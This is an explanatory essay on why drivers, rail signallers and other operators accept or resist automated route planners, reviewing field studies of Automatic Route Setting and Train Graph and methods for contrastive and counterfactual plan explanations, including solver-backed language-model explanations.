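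Explanation could help here, because a driver can see the other cars but not the passengers waiting elsewhere. The platform could display how many drivers are already on their way to the crowded area and how many requests it expects there. This might make drivers less likely to follow the crowd, but Liu and colleagues' main findings are about why drivers resist the advice, not whether such a display would change their minds. They suggest tailoring communication and incentives to drivers' experience and to the influence of their peers.

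### Good for the fleet, bad for the driver

A driver can understand a plan, believe that it is efficient and still be worse off for following it. Suppose that ten drivers are waiting in a city centre, where six passengers want rides, and two more passengers are waiting in a suburb. Each fare is worth 10, and driving to the suburb costs 5. If nobody moves, each driver has a six in ten chance of a fare, so expected earnings are 6 per driver and total earnings are 60.

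The platform then asks two drivers to go to the suburb. The eight who remain still serve all six passengers in the centre. The two who move each earn 5, the fare of 10 minus the cost of 5.

| | Each of the eight who stay | Each of the two who move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Two move without payment | 7.50 | 5 | 70 |
| Two move and receive 2 each, paid for by the others | 7 | 7 | 70 |

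The plan serves two more passengers and raises the ten drivers' total net earnings from 60 to 70. But the eight drivers who stay gain 12 between them, while the two who move lose 2. Showing the movers that the total rises gives them no financial reason to go, and understanding the plan might even make them less willing. A driver who expects the other to move as asked can stay behind, compete with eight others for six fares, and expect to earn about 6.67 instead of 5.

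Paying each driver who moves 2 solves the problem, because it raises their earnings to 7, more than they would earn by staying. The platform could fund this by taking 0.50 from each of the other eight drivers, and everybody would then earn 1 more than before. Taking turns would produce the same average, with each driver moving one time in five. Explaining the rota might persuade drivers who expected their colleagues to keep to it, although anyone could still gain by skipping a turn.

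The cost of moving determines whether explanation can work without payment. If the trip cost 3 instead of 5, a mover would earn 7, and a driver would refuse to go only if misinformed. In this example, moving benefits the driver if it costs less than about 3.33, and the group if it costs less than 10. If the cost is between those figures, the platform has to pay drivers, compel them, or appeal to their goodwill.

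Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated how drivers might respond if they knew a platform's rules. A language model made decisions for each of 500 drivers on a model of Manhattan's road network, aiming to maximise that driver's own net income. The platform offered drivers payment to move to another area. Drivers declined about 80% of these offers when they didn't know the rules and 25% when they did.

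This large effect is consistent with the example above, because the platform was paying for the moves. Knowing the rules probably made it easier to recognise which offers were worth taking. Human drivers might respond much less, since they may not read the rules carefully between jobs or believe what the platform tells them. The platform didn't necessarily benefit when drivers followed more offers. Disclosure cut its profit by 3.7% under a policy of sending drivers to places where it had just lost passengers, and left profit unchanged under a policy based on demand forecasts.

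The Platform Work Directive, which European Union member states must put into national law by December 2026, will require platforms to give explanations of this kind. Platforms will have to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, how much each one matters and how workers' own behaviour affects the outcome. Wang and Fielbaum cite an analysis of over a million posts in drivers' forums (Rao and colleagues, 2025), which found that drivers most wanted platforms to disclose their rules for pricing, promotions, routing and dispatch.

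Still, drivers' opinions of an algorithm don't depend only on whether they know how it works. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe research by Cameron (2022) on Uber and Lyft drivers. Drivers who focused on customer relationships thought the matching algorithm worked very well, even though they didn't know how it worked, while those who focused on efficiency more often believed it was flawed and skewed. Survey evidence in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2022) also suggests that how attractive drivers find high-demand areas depends on their experience, performance and satisfaction.

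### Planning around drivers' habits

Instead of persuading drivers to accept an unfamiliar route, a company can give them a better version of the route they would have chosen anyway. Dieter and colleagues propose doing this in two steps. A machine-learning model first studies past rounds and predicts the order in which a driver would visit today's customers. An optimiser then searches for the cheapest order that stays close to the prediction:

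minimise the cost of tour *T*, subject to φ(*T*, *T*′) ≤ δ

Here *T*′ is the predicted tour, φ measures how different the two tours are, and δ is the largest difference the company will allow. The cost includes travel and service time, plus penalties for arriving too early or too late.

One of their measures of difference is the Jaro distance, originally a tool for matching records in databases. If a tour has *n* positions, *m* of the stops appear in roughly the same position in both tours, and *t* swaps would put those *m* stops in the same order, then:

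distance = 1 − ⅓ × [2*m*/*n* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*]

A round from a depot to seven customers and back has nine positions, counting the depot at each end. Swapping two neighbouring customers leaves every stop close to its old position, so *m* = 9 and *t* = 1, and the distance is 0.04. Exchanging the first two customers with the last two moves four stops a long way, so *m* = 5 and *t* = 0, and the distance is 0.30. With a limit of δ = 0.1, the optimiser could suggest only the first change.

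If δ is zero, the planner can recommend only what it predicts the driver will do anyway. Drivers might then accept nearly every plan, but the plans would save nothing. A higher δ allows larger savings but makes drivers more likely to reject the plan. The value of the method depends on how much familiarity increases acceptance. For example, if the fastest route would save 30 minutes but drivers would follow it on only 20% of days, it would save an average of 6 minutes a day. A more familiar route that saved 12 minutes would save more on average if drivers followed it on 70% of days (8.4 minutes), but less if they followed it on 40% (4.8 minutes).

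Dieter and colleagues demonstrate their method on 6,112 rounds that Amazon drivers completed in five US metropolitan areas in 2018, averaging 148 customers each. The data contain the routes drivers took but not the ones Amazon had planned, so they can't show which plans drivers rejected. Dieter and colleagues suppose that drivers will comply more with tours based on past patterns, but they don't measure this. They acknowledge that the idea is speculation, though they consider it reasonable.

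A field experiment outside transport provides some supporting evidence. Workers who choose the products for vending machines often ignored an algorithm's recommendations, but followed them more when the algorithm took their own beliefs into account (Kawaguchi, 2021, cited in Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul). However, ignoring the advice hadn't lowered performance, so greater acceptance was not obviously an improvement.

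The method also relies on the doubtful assumption that a habit shared by many drivers reflects knowledge, such as where they can park, while personal quirks differ from driver to driver and largely disappear from the predictions. Shanghai's couriers shared a preference for the nearest stop that probably made their rounds longer, and ride-hailing drivers copy one another. A model trained on such behaviour would learn the shared mistakes along with the local knowledge. Asking drivers to give a reason when they leave a route would help separate the two.

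In ride-hailing, *i-Rebalance* (2024) used a field study of how 99 drivers responded to suggested locations to estimate what other drivers would accept. Its system makes recommendations to drivers one at a time, in an order chosen to cover the places short of cars while sending drivers to areas they like. *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (2024) adds that a driver's willingness to follow advice changes with the results of earlier advice, so its planner estimates each driver's current confidence before deciding whom to send where. A trip that earns the driver nothing also makes the driver less likely to accept the next recommendation.

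## Do rail signallers and air traffic controllers distrust automation because they do not understand it?

Railway signallers who work with Automatic Route Setting (ARS) often find out what it has decided only when it acts, whereas a driver can look at a suggested route before rejecting it. If a lack of understanding makes operators distrust planners anywhere, it should do so among these signallers. A field study of ARS concluded that understanding matters more than how well the software performs, but the study was small, and signallers also have other reasons to intervene.

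### How ARS decides which train goes first

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) came into use in about 1989 and ran in 11 British signalling centres by 2010. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) describes how it works. Each day, ARS downloads the timetable for its area. When a train arrives, ARS reads its identity code, looks up its path and sets the points and signals ahead of it, keeping two green signals in front of the driver where possible. A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any route that conflicts with one already set, whether ARS or a signaller requested it, so a bad decision by ARS should cause a delay rather than a collision.

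Choosing between late trains is harder. ARS lists the trains whose paths could conflict because they need the same piece of track or their lines cross. Every ten seconds it checks whether any train needs another stretch of route. If one does, ARS compares it with each train it could conflict with and works out which order would cause less weighted delay, using the trains' types, their lateness and the timetable ahead. It sets the route if the train should go first in every comparison and the track is available. Otherwise it checks again ten seconds later.

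Suppose a late freight train and an express reach a junction together. Letting the freight go first would delay the express by four minutes, and letting the express go first would delay the freight by three. If each minute of the express's delay counts double, ARS compares 8 with 3 and sends the express first. But if the freight is so late that each minute of its delay counts triple, the comparison is 8 against 9, and the freight goes first.

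These weights are invented, but they show why someone who knows the general method may still be unable to predict what ARS will do. The real weights differ by location, so every workstation needs its own version of the software. Even Network Rail, which owns and runs the tracks, did not have enough in-house knowledge to confirm Balfe's account of the process, so Balfe had to ask the engineers who designed it.

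### Guessing what it will do

ARS does not show which route it will set next, and it couldn't give a firm forecast because it makes no decision until a route is due. Signallers can query it about a particular train and get a short, basic explanation, such as that another train has priority, but they have learned to be wary of these replies. One described asking why a freight train was waiting, being told that another train had priority, and then seeing ARS set the freight train's route 30 seconds later. The reply may well have been true when the signaller asked, but ARS had since recalculated.

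Balfe interviewed eight signallers and two experts, and analysed eight videos of signallers that other researchers had recorded in 1999. Predictability came up 53 times, more than any other theme. Signallers' training did little to help, since the nine-week course for new recruits did not cover Automatic Route Setting (ARS).

A signaller who is watching a junction because it often causes trouble might see a late freight train and an express both heading for it. The signaller wants the express to go first but can't tell whether automatic route setting (ARS) will route the trains in that order. Waiting to find out is risky, because once ARS has cleared the signal for the freight, the signaller should not turn it back to red in front of the approaching train unless absolutely necessary. So the signaller places an electronic "reminder" on the freight's signal early, which stops ARS from setting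 a route there, and removes it when the express has passed.

Blocking ARS can be sensible even if it is usually right. Suppose the signaller expects it to choose correctly four times in five, and a wrong choice causes a ten-minute delay. Leaving ARS alone then causes an average delay of two minutes per choice, whereas an intervention takes about eight seconds. The signaller does best to block ARS every time, although four in five of these blocks are unnecessary. With a reliable preview of the next route, the signaller could intervene only when ARS was about to choose wrongly.

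Reminders are a safety device, used for purposes such as keeping trains away from people working on the track. Balfe warns that signallers who constantly apply and remove them to control ARS may come to take them less seriously.

One signaller interviewed had worked with a version of ARS that only followed the timetable, because there had been no money to program it to resolve conflicts. The signaller found it very predictable. It once sent a train in an unexpected direction, but the timetable had changed and ARS was right. A single interview is weak evidence, but it suggests that conflict resolution makes ARS hard to predict. A simpler planner may be easier to work with even though it does less.

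### What separated the signallers who intervened less

Balfe and colleagues tested whether signallers' opinions of ARS were related to how they used it. They observed signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres, three times at each workstation. Every observation ran from 4:30 to 6:00 pm so that traffic at a given workstation would be nearly the same each time. Every five seconds, a researcher recorded what the signaller was doing. The 21 participants were all men with at least five years' experience of ARS.

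On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, though the share spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Only one signaller chose not to use Automatic Route Setting (ARS). Afterwards, each participant rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale.

The researchers then sorted 19 of the signallers into low, medium and high interveners by comparing those who had worked at the same workstation. Eight were low interveners and five were high. The table shows the statements on which these two groups differed significantly. The *t* value is the difference between the groups' average ratings divided by the standard error of that difference. With 13 people, it has to exceed about 2.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

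| Statement | Who agreed more | Size of *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Understands how ARS works | Low interveners | 2.85 |
| Understands why it makes its decisions | Low interveners | 2.78 |
| Trusts ARS | Low interveners | 2.48 |
| Can rely on it to function as it should | Low interveners | 2.43 |
| It gives explicit information about what it intends | Low interveners | 2.39 |
| Feels certain it will cope, even without a reason to expect so | Low interveners | 2.37 |
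| It is very unpredictable | High interveners | 2.34 |

High and low interveners did not differ significantly on any of the three statements about competence, meaning how well ARS does its job. Signallers who monitored a lot also did not express less trust than those who monitored little. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding, rather than reliability or competence, was the main difference between high and low interveners.

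Earlier laboratory research had suggested the opposite. In much of it, participants used a simulated pasteurisation plant and relied on its automatic controls only as far as they trusted them. The controls' competence best predicted that trust. Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust in real, safety-critical automation may be fundamentally different from trust in the laboratory.

A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of study compare different things. Experimenters can make the automation better for some participants than for others, whereas signallers at the same workstation all use the same ARS. The signallers also largely agreed about its competence, with all of them thinking it performed well in normal conditions and most thinking it performed badly in disruption. A shared belief may explain why they all intervene, but it can't explain why some intervene more than others. Balfe's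 thesis raises this possibility too.

For example, suppose ARS makes four bad choices an hour and every signaller corrects them. Signallers who can't predict ARS also block three good choices an hour to be safe. A comparison of the two groups would show only the effect of predictability, even though ARS's poor competence causes four of the seven hourly interventions by signallers who can't predict it.

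### Does understanding make signallers leave it alone?

The ranking of understanding above everything else is uncertain. The *t* values in the table run only from 2.34 to 2.85, a small spread for a comparison of 13 people. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 19 tests, so the seven found are more than chance would normally explain. But answers to similar statements tend to rise and fall together, and none of the results would remain significant after a standard correction for running 19 tests.

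Ninety minutes is also a short time for classifying someone. The researchers happened to watch one signaller twice at the same workstation, on days when everything was reportedly running smoothly, and he spent very different amounts of time intervening on each occasion.

Low interveners were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intentions. This is odd, because ARS does not indicate what it will do next, and the signallers being compared used the same workstations. Low interveners may have queried ARS more often, or they may have liked it and answered favourably about everything, including their own understanding of it.

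The questionnaire didn't test that understanding. Six signallers disagreed that ARS always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, but Balfe points out that a computer following rules must do so. These signallers probably didn't know which circumstances ARS was taking into account. Low interveners also tended to feel certain that ARS would cope even when they had no reason to expect it to. That is not a sign of calibrated trust, so their overconfidence could explain part of the difference between the groups.

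Using automation may also lead operators to understand it. Signallers at Edinburgh initially preferred to work without ARS, but managers insisted they leave it on. They gradually became better at using it, and by the time of Balfe's research they seemed to prefer it. Better programming and timetable data probably also helped. Conversely, a signaller who always blocks ARS at a junction never finds out what it would have done there.

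Some signallers leave ARS alone for reasons unrelated to trust or understanding. The railway attributes each delay to whoever caused it. One signaller said it was better not to step in, even when ARS was about to make a stupid move, because a signaller who steps in becomes responsible for any resulting delay. These signallers could protect themselves by letting ARS make the mistake, whereas flight dispatchers do so by overriding the computer.

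Still, the interviews make it more plausible that poor understanding causes some interventions. Several signallers said they blocked ARS because they didn't know what it would do. A stronger test would be to give a randomly chosen group of signallers a preview of ARS's decisions, or training in how it makes them, and measure whether they intervened less and whether their trains ran any later. Balfe recommended a display of ARS's planned actions but did not test one.

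### When understanding is a reason to intervene

A signaller who understands ARS well will know about many situations it handles badly. For example, it can't detect that a train has broken down, so it may keep giving that train priority while others queue behind it. It also doesn't account for speed restrictions. In one of the videos, a train was still timetabled to run through a section of track closed for engineering work, and the signaller had to route it round the closure by hand.

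ARS may also be designed for the wrong goal. After it was designed, the railway adopted a punctuality measure that penalises trains arriving five or more minutes late. A signaller might therefore hold back a train that has already missed the limit to keep another within it, even if this adds to the total delay.

A simulator experiment by Balfe gives some idea of how well signallers and ARS perform together. Six signallers each worked through the same half-hour scenario once by hand, once with a simpler aid that keeps setting the same route for successive trains, and once with ARS. The order of these conditions varied between signallers. Halfway through the scenario, a station platform closed. The simulator scored the signallers on the delay they caused and recovered.

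| Average per signaller | By hand | Simpler aid | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload rating (1 to 9) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Routes the signaller set | 254 | 81 | 31 |
| Reminders the signaller applied | 4 | 6 | 27 |

Signallers performed significantly better with ARS than by hand, and with less effort, so rejecting it altogether would have been a mistake. But they still applied a reminder nearly once a minute on average, partly to keep ARS away from the closed platform. ARS never ran unsupervised, so the experiment can't show whether these interventions raised or lowered its score.

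### A tool that operators liked less after using it

*Using Cognitive Artefacts to Aid Decision-Making in Railway Signalling Operations* (Charles, 2014) studies Train Graph, a planning tool that shows much more than ARS does. It draws each train as a line on a chart of place against time, extends the line into the future and marks where trains will conflict. A later version also suggested solutions and predicted the delay from each. Network Rail introduced the tool on the East Coast main line in December 2010, and then more widely. Charles interviewed 20 signalling managers and train running controllers at 11 sites, and collected questionnaires from 90 people who had just trained on the tool and 48 who already had it.

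Existing users were significantly less positive than new users on most questions, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. They averaged 4.1 out of 7 when asked whether Train Graph gave more useful information than existing systems, compared with 6.0 for new users. Yet existing users were more likely to say it was easy to learn, and less likely to say they would struggle to explain its benefits.

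The comparison is rough because new users filled in their forms straight after training and handed them to the trainers, while only 48 of about 200 existing users replied to an online survey. Some existing users may also have been judging an earlier, clumsier version. But the comparison at least shows that operators can find a tool easy to learn and still see little use for it.

Much of the distrust came from bad input data. One freight company would book three alternative routes for a train and use only one, so Train Graph warned of conflicts with trains that would never run. One signalling manager said that 90% of the conflicts it showed were wrong or didn't exist. Charles doubts that the figure was so high, but the manager clearly had a low opinion of the tool. Several others said they might use it more if the data were accurate.

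Managers trusted the older text-based system that supplied Train Graph's data. Charles suggests that people had to search for errors in the old system, whereas Train Graph made them visible. Managers therefore seem to have blamed Train Graph for errors that came from the old system.

Other obstacles had nothing to do with trust. Some offices lacked a spare screen, or a computer powerful enough to run Train Graph alongside their other software. Signalling managers, who oversee a limited area, often saw little need to look hours ahead. Controllers responsible for a whole route found the tool more useful, and one said it made them more confident in their decisions.

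People who trusted the tool's data also tended to find the tool clear and undemanding. Charles suggests that trusting the data may make a tool seem easier to read. This reverses the usual argument for explanation, which is that clarity leads to trust.

Charles also ran an experiment that suggests a tool can improve operators' decisions while giving them less practice in making them. Sixty people with no signalling experience reassigned trains to station platforms using a printed list, a printed chart or an electronic chart that warned them of clashes. In the last of the ten problems, 19 of 20 people with the electronic chart found the best solution, compared with 8 of 17 with the printed chart and 2 of the 10 who answered using the list. But Charles judged that those with the list, who had to work everything out for themselves, understood the task better.

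### Knowing the tool and knowing the algorithm

Understanding a planner can mean knowing how its algorithm works, or knowing from experience what it tends to do and where it goes wrong. A signaller may not know how ARS calculates weighted delay but know that it always mishandles trains leaving a certain depot. Signallers watch such places closely and leave ARS to run the quieter stretches. One signaller called ARS "predictably unpredictable" because experience had shown what it might fail to do.

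This practical understanding is often more useful than technical knowledge for deciding when to intervene. Operators may also disbelieve a technical explanation, even one that is correct in general, if they can't reconcile it with the decisions they see on the screen. One of Balfe's experts had heard an account of how ARS makes its decisions but didn't believe it because it didn't match what ARS did in use.

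Air traffic controllers appear to acquire practical understanding in a similar way. Procter and Rouncefield's 2025 ethnography of UK controllers describes how they learn where they can trust a tool by using it and talking to colleagues, neither of which requires knowing the algorithm. An ethnography can describe how this trust develops, but experiments are needed to test whether explanations would make controllers accept more advisories.

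Golightly and Dadashi report that railway controllers who manage disruption also want to see the reasoning behind the options they are offered. This makes sense, because operators are likely to have the least practical understanding of the automation during a major disruption. A signaller sees ARS handle an ordinary rush hour hundreds of times a year, but may never have seen it handle a particular combination of a flooded line, a failed train and a closed platform.

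Practical understanding can also go out of date. Signallers told Balfe that a new timetable often brought new errors, and new software could change which junctions need watching. An operator who knows only the old pattern may trust the planner where it now makes mistakes, until somebody explains what has changed.

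## How can a planner explain its plan?

The signaller who asked Automatic Route Setting (ARS) why a freight train was waiting learned only that another train had priority. The reply left out how ARS weighs delays, how much delay letting the freight train go first would cause, and that ARS would soon check again. Any of these would count as an explanation, but each would settle a different doubt.

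A small delivery round shows the differences. A van leaves its depot at 9:00, drives 1 km a minute, spends five minutes at each stop and then returns to the depot. Customers P and Q face each other across the road 2 km from the depot, and R is 10 km further along the same road. The van must reach P by 9:10 and R by 9:20, while Q has no deadline. The planner's order is P, R, Q, and the driver wants to know why the van has to leave P without serving Q, drive to R and then come back.

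| Subject of the explanation | What the driver might learn |
|---|---|
| The method | The software looks for the shortest round that meets every deadline |
| The inputs | R's deadline is 9:20, and every stop takes five minutes |
| The chosen plan | The van reaches P at 9:02, R at 9:17 and Q at 9:32 |
| The rejected alternative | Going to Q straight after P would make the van two minutes late at R |
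| The planner's limits | The software has no information about parking or today's traffic |

Showing how a planner works may not explain its plan. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two tools that warn air traffic controllers about conflicts between aircraft. One is transparent because it reveals its whole neural network, but the network is too complex for a controller to follow. The other is explainable because it tells the controller that two flight paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes, even though its workings are hidden.

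### What people ask about a plan

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, suggest that people who ask a planner "why did you do that?" often mean "why didn't you do what I would have done?" They argue that people who question a plan don't usually want the algorithm's steps in plain English. Many planners choose an action because they estimate that it brings the goal closer. That is true of almost every step in the plan, so it doesn't help someone who finds one of them odd.

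In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues collected the questions that 15 people asked about plans in three scenarios. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive, meaning that the person was asking why the plan did one thing rather than another. In 75 of those 151, the person asked why the plan included a particular action. The researchers took this to mean why the plan didn't leave that action out, but some participants may have had a different alternative in mind, or none.

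The participants also knew the rules and goals of each scenario beforehand. People who are new to a planner may have broader questions. Krarup and colleagues mention an automated drilling system whose users at first wanted to check that its model of the job was correct. They asked about particular choices only once they trusted it. A depot that installs new routing software may therefore need to explain the software's inputs first.

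A survey of factory planners suggests that people want to be able to inspect a method but don't want to read about it every day. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, questioned all 11 production planners at a manufacturer that was about to replace its scheduling software. Eight wanted a detailed description of the algorithms, but nine wanted any information about the search to fit in a tooltip. One suggested that the software log a full description without displaying it.

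When asked about repairing a schedule after a late delivery, all 11 agreed that they didn't need to see everything inside the software. They said a good rating on the goals that mattered would be enough if it came with a description of the schedule and the reasons for the rating. Eight wanted to know why a schedule might be worth choosing even though it broke a constraint. These preferences come from people in a factory rather than a control room who had not yet used such explanations, so they are more useful for deciding which explanations to try than for judging whether they work.

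### Solving the problem again with the operator's idea

Software can answer a contrastive question by trying out the alternative:

1. Compute the best plan and record its cost.
2. Turn the operator's question into a constraint. "Why doesn't Q follow P?" becomes "visit Q immediately after P".
3. Add this constraint to the original problem and solve it again.
4. Check that the new plan obeys all the original rules.
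5. Report how much more the new plan costs. If there is no permitted plan, report which constraints the alternative breaks.

The operator can then accept the original plan, take the alternative or ask something else. The number to report is:

extra cost = lowest cost of any permitted plan that includes the alternative − lowest cost of any permitted plan

If the software finds the true minimum both times, the extra cost can't be negative, because every plan that includes the alternative was already available in the first search. If the two plans tie, the extra cost is zero, and the operator's idea is just as good by the planner's measure.

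For the van, only two orders put Q straight after P. The order R, P, Q reaches P at 9:27, which is 17 minutes late. The other possibility is the driver's:

| | Planner's order: P, R, Q | Driver's order: P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at P | 9:02 | 9:02 |
| Arrives at Q | 9:32 | 9:07 |
| Arrives at R | 9:17 | 9:22 |
| Returns to depot | 9:39 | 9:39 |
| Total distance | 24 km | 24 km |

Neither order meets both deadlines, so the second search finds no permitted plan. Relaxing the deadlines lets the planner give a more useful answer than "impossible": the driver's order would get the van to R at 9:22, two minutes late, and would save no distance.

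A driver who had assumed that the planner was wasting 20 km now has a good reason to follow its plan. But if the driver knows that R accepts deliveries until 9:30, the explanation has exposed a wrong input. With the correct deadline the two orders tie, and the driver has a reason to prefer P, Q, R because one parking space will do for both P and Q, a factor the software doesn't include.

The five minutes allowed for Q could be wrong too. If the van is already parked across the road and the delivery takes three minutes or less, the driver can reach R by 9:20. In both cases the explanation leads the driver to override the plan and make a better decision. A company that judged explanations only by how many drivers accepted their routes would count both cases as failures.

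### What the extra cost leaves out

Comparing two plans can show which is better without showing why. Fox and colleagues give the example of two rovers that must photograph an object and collect samples. The plan takes 53 time units and assigns a rock sample to the first rover. When a user asks why the second rover doesn't take it, the planner rules out the first rover for that job and produces a plan that takes 63. The second rover now does all the work, which seems strange. This happens because the first rover can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the right camera, so the rock sample is the only useful job it can do.

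The software may also satisfy the constraint without addressing what the user meant to ask. Fox and colleagues warn that a planner can undo the user's suggestion and go back to its original plan. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots complete their deliveries in 20 minutes, and a user asks why one of them didn't prepare a certain shelf. In the new plan, which takes 23 minutes, the robot prepares the shelf but the shelf is never used. When Krarup and colleagues also required the shelf to contribute to a delivery, as the user may have meant, the plan took 29 minutes.

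In a second study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to explore this warehouse plan. All of them could ask questions and see the resulting plans, but for half of them the software also highlighted the changes and costs. That half gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others, and asked more questions on average (5.1 against 3.7). The result supports showing people a clear comparison. It doesn't show that contrastive answers are better than none, because both groups received them. The study also measured satisfaction rather than the quality of decisions. Some of those who saw the highlighted comparison still wanted the logic behind each action.

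### Asking which input would have to change

The software could instead find the smallest change to the inputs that would make the driver's order of stops acceptable. For the van, moving R's deadline from 9:20 to 9:22 is enough. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The driver learns which fact to check, and one who has often delivered to R at 9:25 will see at once that the deadline is wrong.

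Several recent papers develop this idea for transport. *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* (2026) looks for the smallest change that would make a user's preferred route the shortest. In a small example from *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025), the best way to keep a route out of a city centre is to waive the toll on another road. This explanation is more useful to whoever sets the tolls than to a driver, who can't change them.

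*Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) uses train scheduling in the Netherlands as one of its examples, and suggests that counterfactual explanations could help several parties negotiate. For instance, an operator who wanted a later departure could find out what another operator would have to give up. The paper recommends combining these explanations with ordinary what-if tests, which are usually much easier to compute. When no plan works, as may happen after a line closes, *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) proposes searching for changes to the problem that would make it solvable.

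The smallest change that would make the driver's order work may not be sensible. For example, it might require the van to drive at 75 km/h instead of 60. Designers therefore have to decide which inputs the search may alter. Deadlines, service times and road closures are more promising choices than the length of a road.

### When the first plan wasn't the best

Large routing problems have too many possible plans for software to be sure of finding the best one in the time available, so the software often uses a heuristic, a method that finds a good plan quickly without proving that nothing better exists. When an operator asks why the planner didn't make a particular change, testing that change can therefore reveal a better plan. For example, the planner's route might take 300 minutes and the version with the operator's change 290.

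Krarup and colleagues found that even random questions about a plan can lead to a better one. They generated 840 questions about standard test problems, which involved lifts, trucks stacking crates and the crew of a space station. On the harder problems, many questions led to better plans. The largest improvement cut a plan's duration from 256 time units to 171. None of the plans for the easiest problems improved, perhaps because they were already optimal.

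Random questions contain no insight into the problem, so these gains came from redirecting the search. An extra constraint can rule out many mediocre plans that the software would otherwise have spent time examining. An experienced operator's questions might produce larger gains, but this experiment didn't test that.

The same weakness can make an operator's idea look worse than it is. One random question nearly doubled a plan's duration. For 86 of the 840 questions, the software found no plan within the time limit (three minutes for most problems), but none of these had been proved impossible. An explanation should therefore distinguish "this can't be done" from "the search didn't find a way to do it".

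Some solvers can also calculate a lower bound, a cost that no plan can beat. Suppose the current plan costs 100, the best plan found with the operator's change costs 108, and the solver has proved that no plan with the change can cost less than 97. The best possible plan with the change could then cost anywhere from 3 less to 8 more than the current plan, so telling the operator "Your idea costs 8 more" would be misleading.

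The factory planners in Heider and colleagues' survey cared about this kind of uncertainty. Two always wanted to know how late in the search the software had found its schedule, and eight wanted at least a warning if it had found the schedule near the end, when more computing time might have helped. Nine rated it highly or very highly important to explain why the search had stopped finding new schedules.

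Answering questions need not slow a planner much. In Krarup and colleagues' tests, the median question about each problem added less than four seconds to the time their planner needed to find a first plan. When they added 12 constraints one after another, the planner still solved 20 of 30 problems with all 12 in place. A controller with a minute to decide could ask a question or two about a small problem, while a depot manager preparing tomorrow's rounds has time for a longer exchange.

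### Tools for routes and work schedules

Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations*, designed a system that explains schedules for companies that send employees to jobs at different addresses. It grew out of questions that clients were asking DecisionBrain, a French software firm, such as why an employee called Ellen doesn't do task 27 straight after task 17, even though her route passes close by. DecisionBrain's staff spent a lot of time studying the client's data and schedule before they could answer.

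In the new system, users choose a question from a fixed list and fill in the names and tasks. The software turns the question into a mathematical problem, checks whether that problem has a solution and puts the result into prewritten text. Most answers arrive fast enough for interactive use. The fixed wording makes it difficult for the software to give a made-up reason, but users can only ask questions the designers anticipated.

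*RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to a single route. If a user asks why the vehicle went from B to C instead of D, the software keeps the route as far as B, forces the move to D, and finds the best way to finish from there. It then compares the two routes' lengths and the share of remaining stops that each can reach.

Keeping the first part of the route makes sense for a driver who has already driven it, but less so for someone planning tomorrow's round, because a move to D might work well if the earlier stops came in a different order. The comparison would then make the user's idea look worse than it is.

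RouteExplainer also labels each move with a reason. It chooses the label by solving the problem again without delivery windows. If the vehicle would still make the same move, the label is "route length", and otherwise it is "time window". Because this is slow for many routes, Kikuta and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the labels. On a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, the network scored about 93 to 95 out of 100 for routes with delivery windows, and between 67 and 79 for harder problems, where the vehicle could also skip stops. The software could therefore report the correct lengths for two routes but give a wrong reason for one of the moves.

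Kikuta and colleagues illustrate the final explanations with a sightseeing tour of Kyoto and judge them helpful, but they didn't test them on travellers or drivers. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025), which covers crews who travel between jobs for utility companies, includes a study with industry experts. It reports that the explanations could be useful when a schedule has to change during the day.

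Operators also need to know when a plan is no longer valid. Fox and colleagues describe a system that lists the facts on which a plan depends and watches for changes. In their example, an underwater vehicle detects 215 seconds into its mission that it can't travel directly between two points. The plan uses that link at 401 seconds, so the system can explain why a new plan is necessary and which step would have failed. A similar tool could alert a lorry driver at noon that a road on the afternoon's route had closed, or explain that a closure elsewhere doesn't affect the plan.

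### Putting the answer into words

Fixed templates produce stiff text and can answer only a limited range of questions, so researchers have turned to language models. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) reviews more than 60 studies and sorts the models' work into three roles, none of which is explaining the finished route to a driver: turning a description of a routing problem into mathematics, designing ways to solve it, and coordinating other software.

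A language model can help with the contrastive procedure by turning the operator's question into a constraint and the solver's result into a sentence. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the solver found. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) shows what can go wrong without a solver. When asked why a programming course wasn't in the third semester of a study plan, a language model falsely answered that placing it there would break the prerequisite rules. The question implied that the third semester was impossible, and the model repeated this assumption without checking it. The paper proposes having a solver work out the reasons first, so that the language model only has to put them into words.

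The model can also mistranslate the question. Suppose it turns "why doesn't Q follow P?" into "visit Q at some point after P". The planner's own order, P, R, Q, already satisfies that, so the software would report that the driver's idea is no worse than the original plan and misses no deadline. The driver might then go straight from P to Q and arrive late at R.

*OptiChat* (2025) describes a system that lets people question an optimisation model in ordinary language, and tests it on 172 questions with known answers. For "why not" questions, a second call to a language model compares the cost in the system's answer with the correct cost. The researchers then check by hand the answers it marked correct, because a wrong constraint occasionally produces the right cost.

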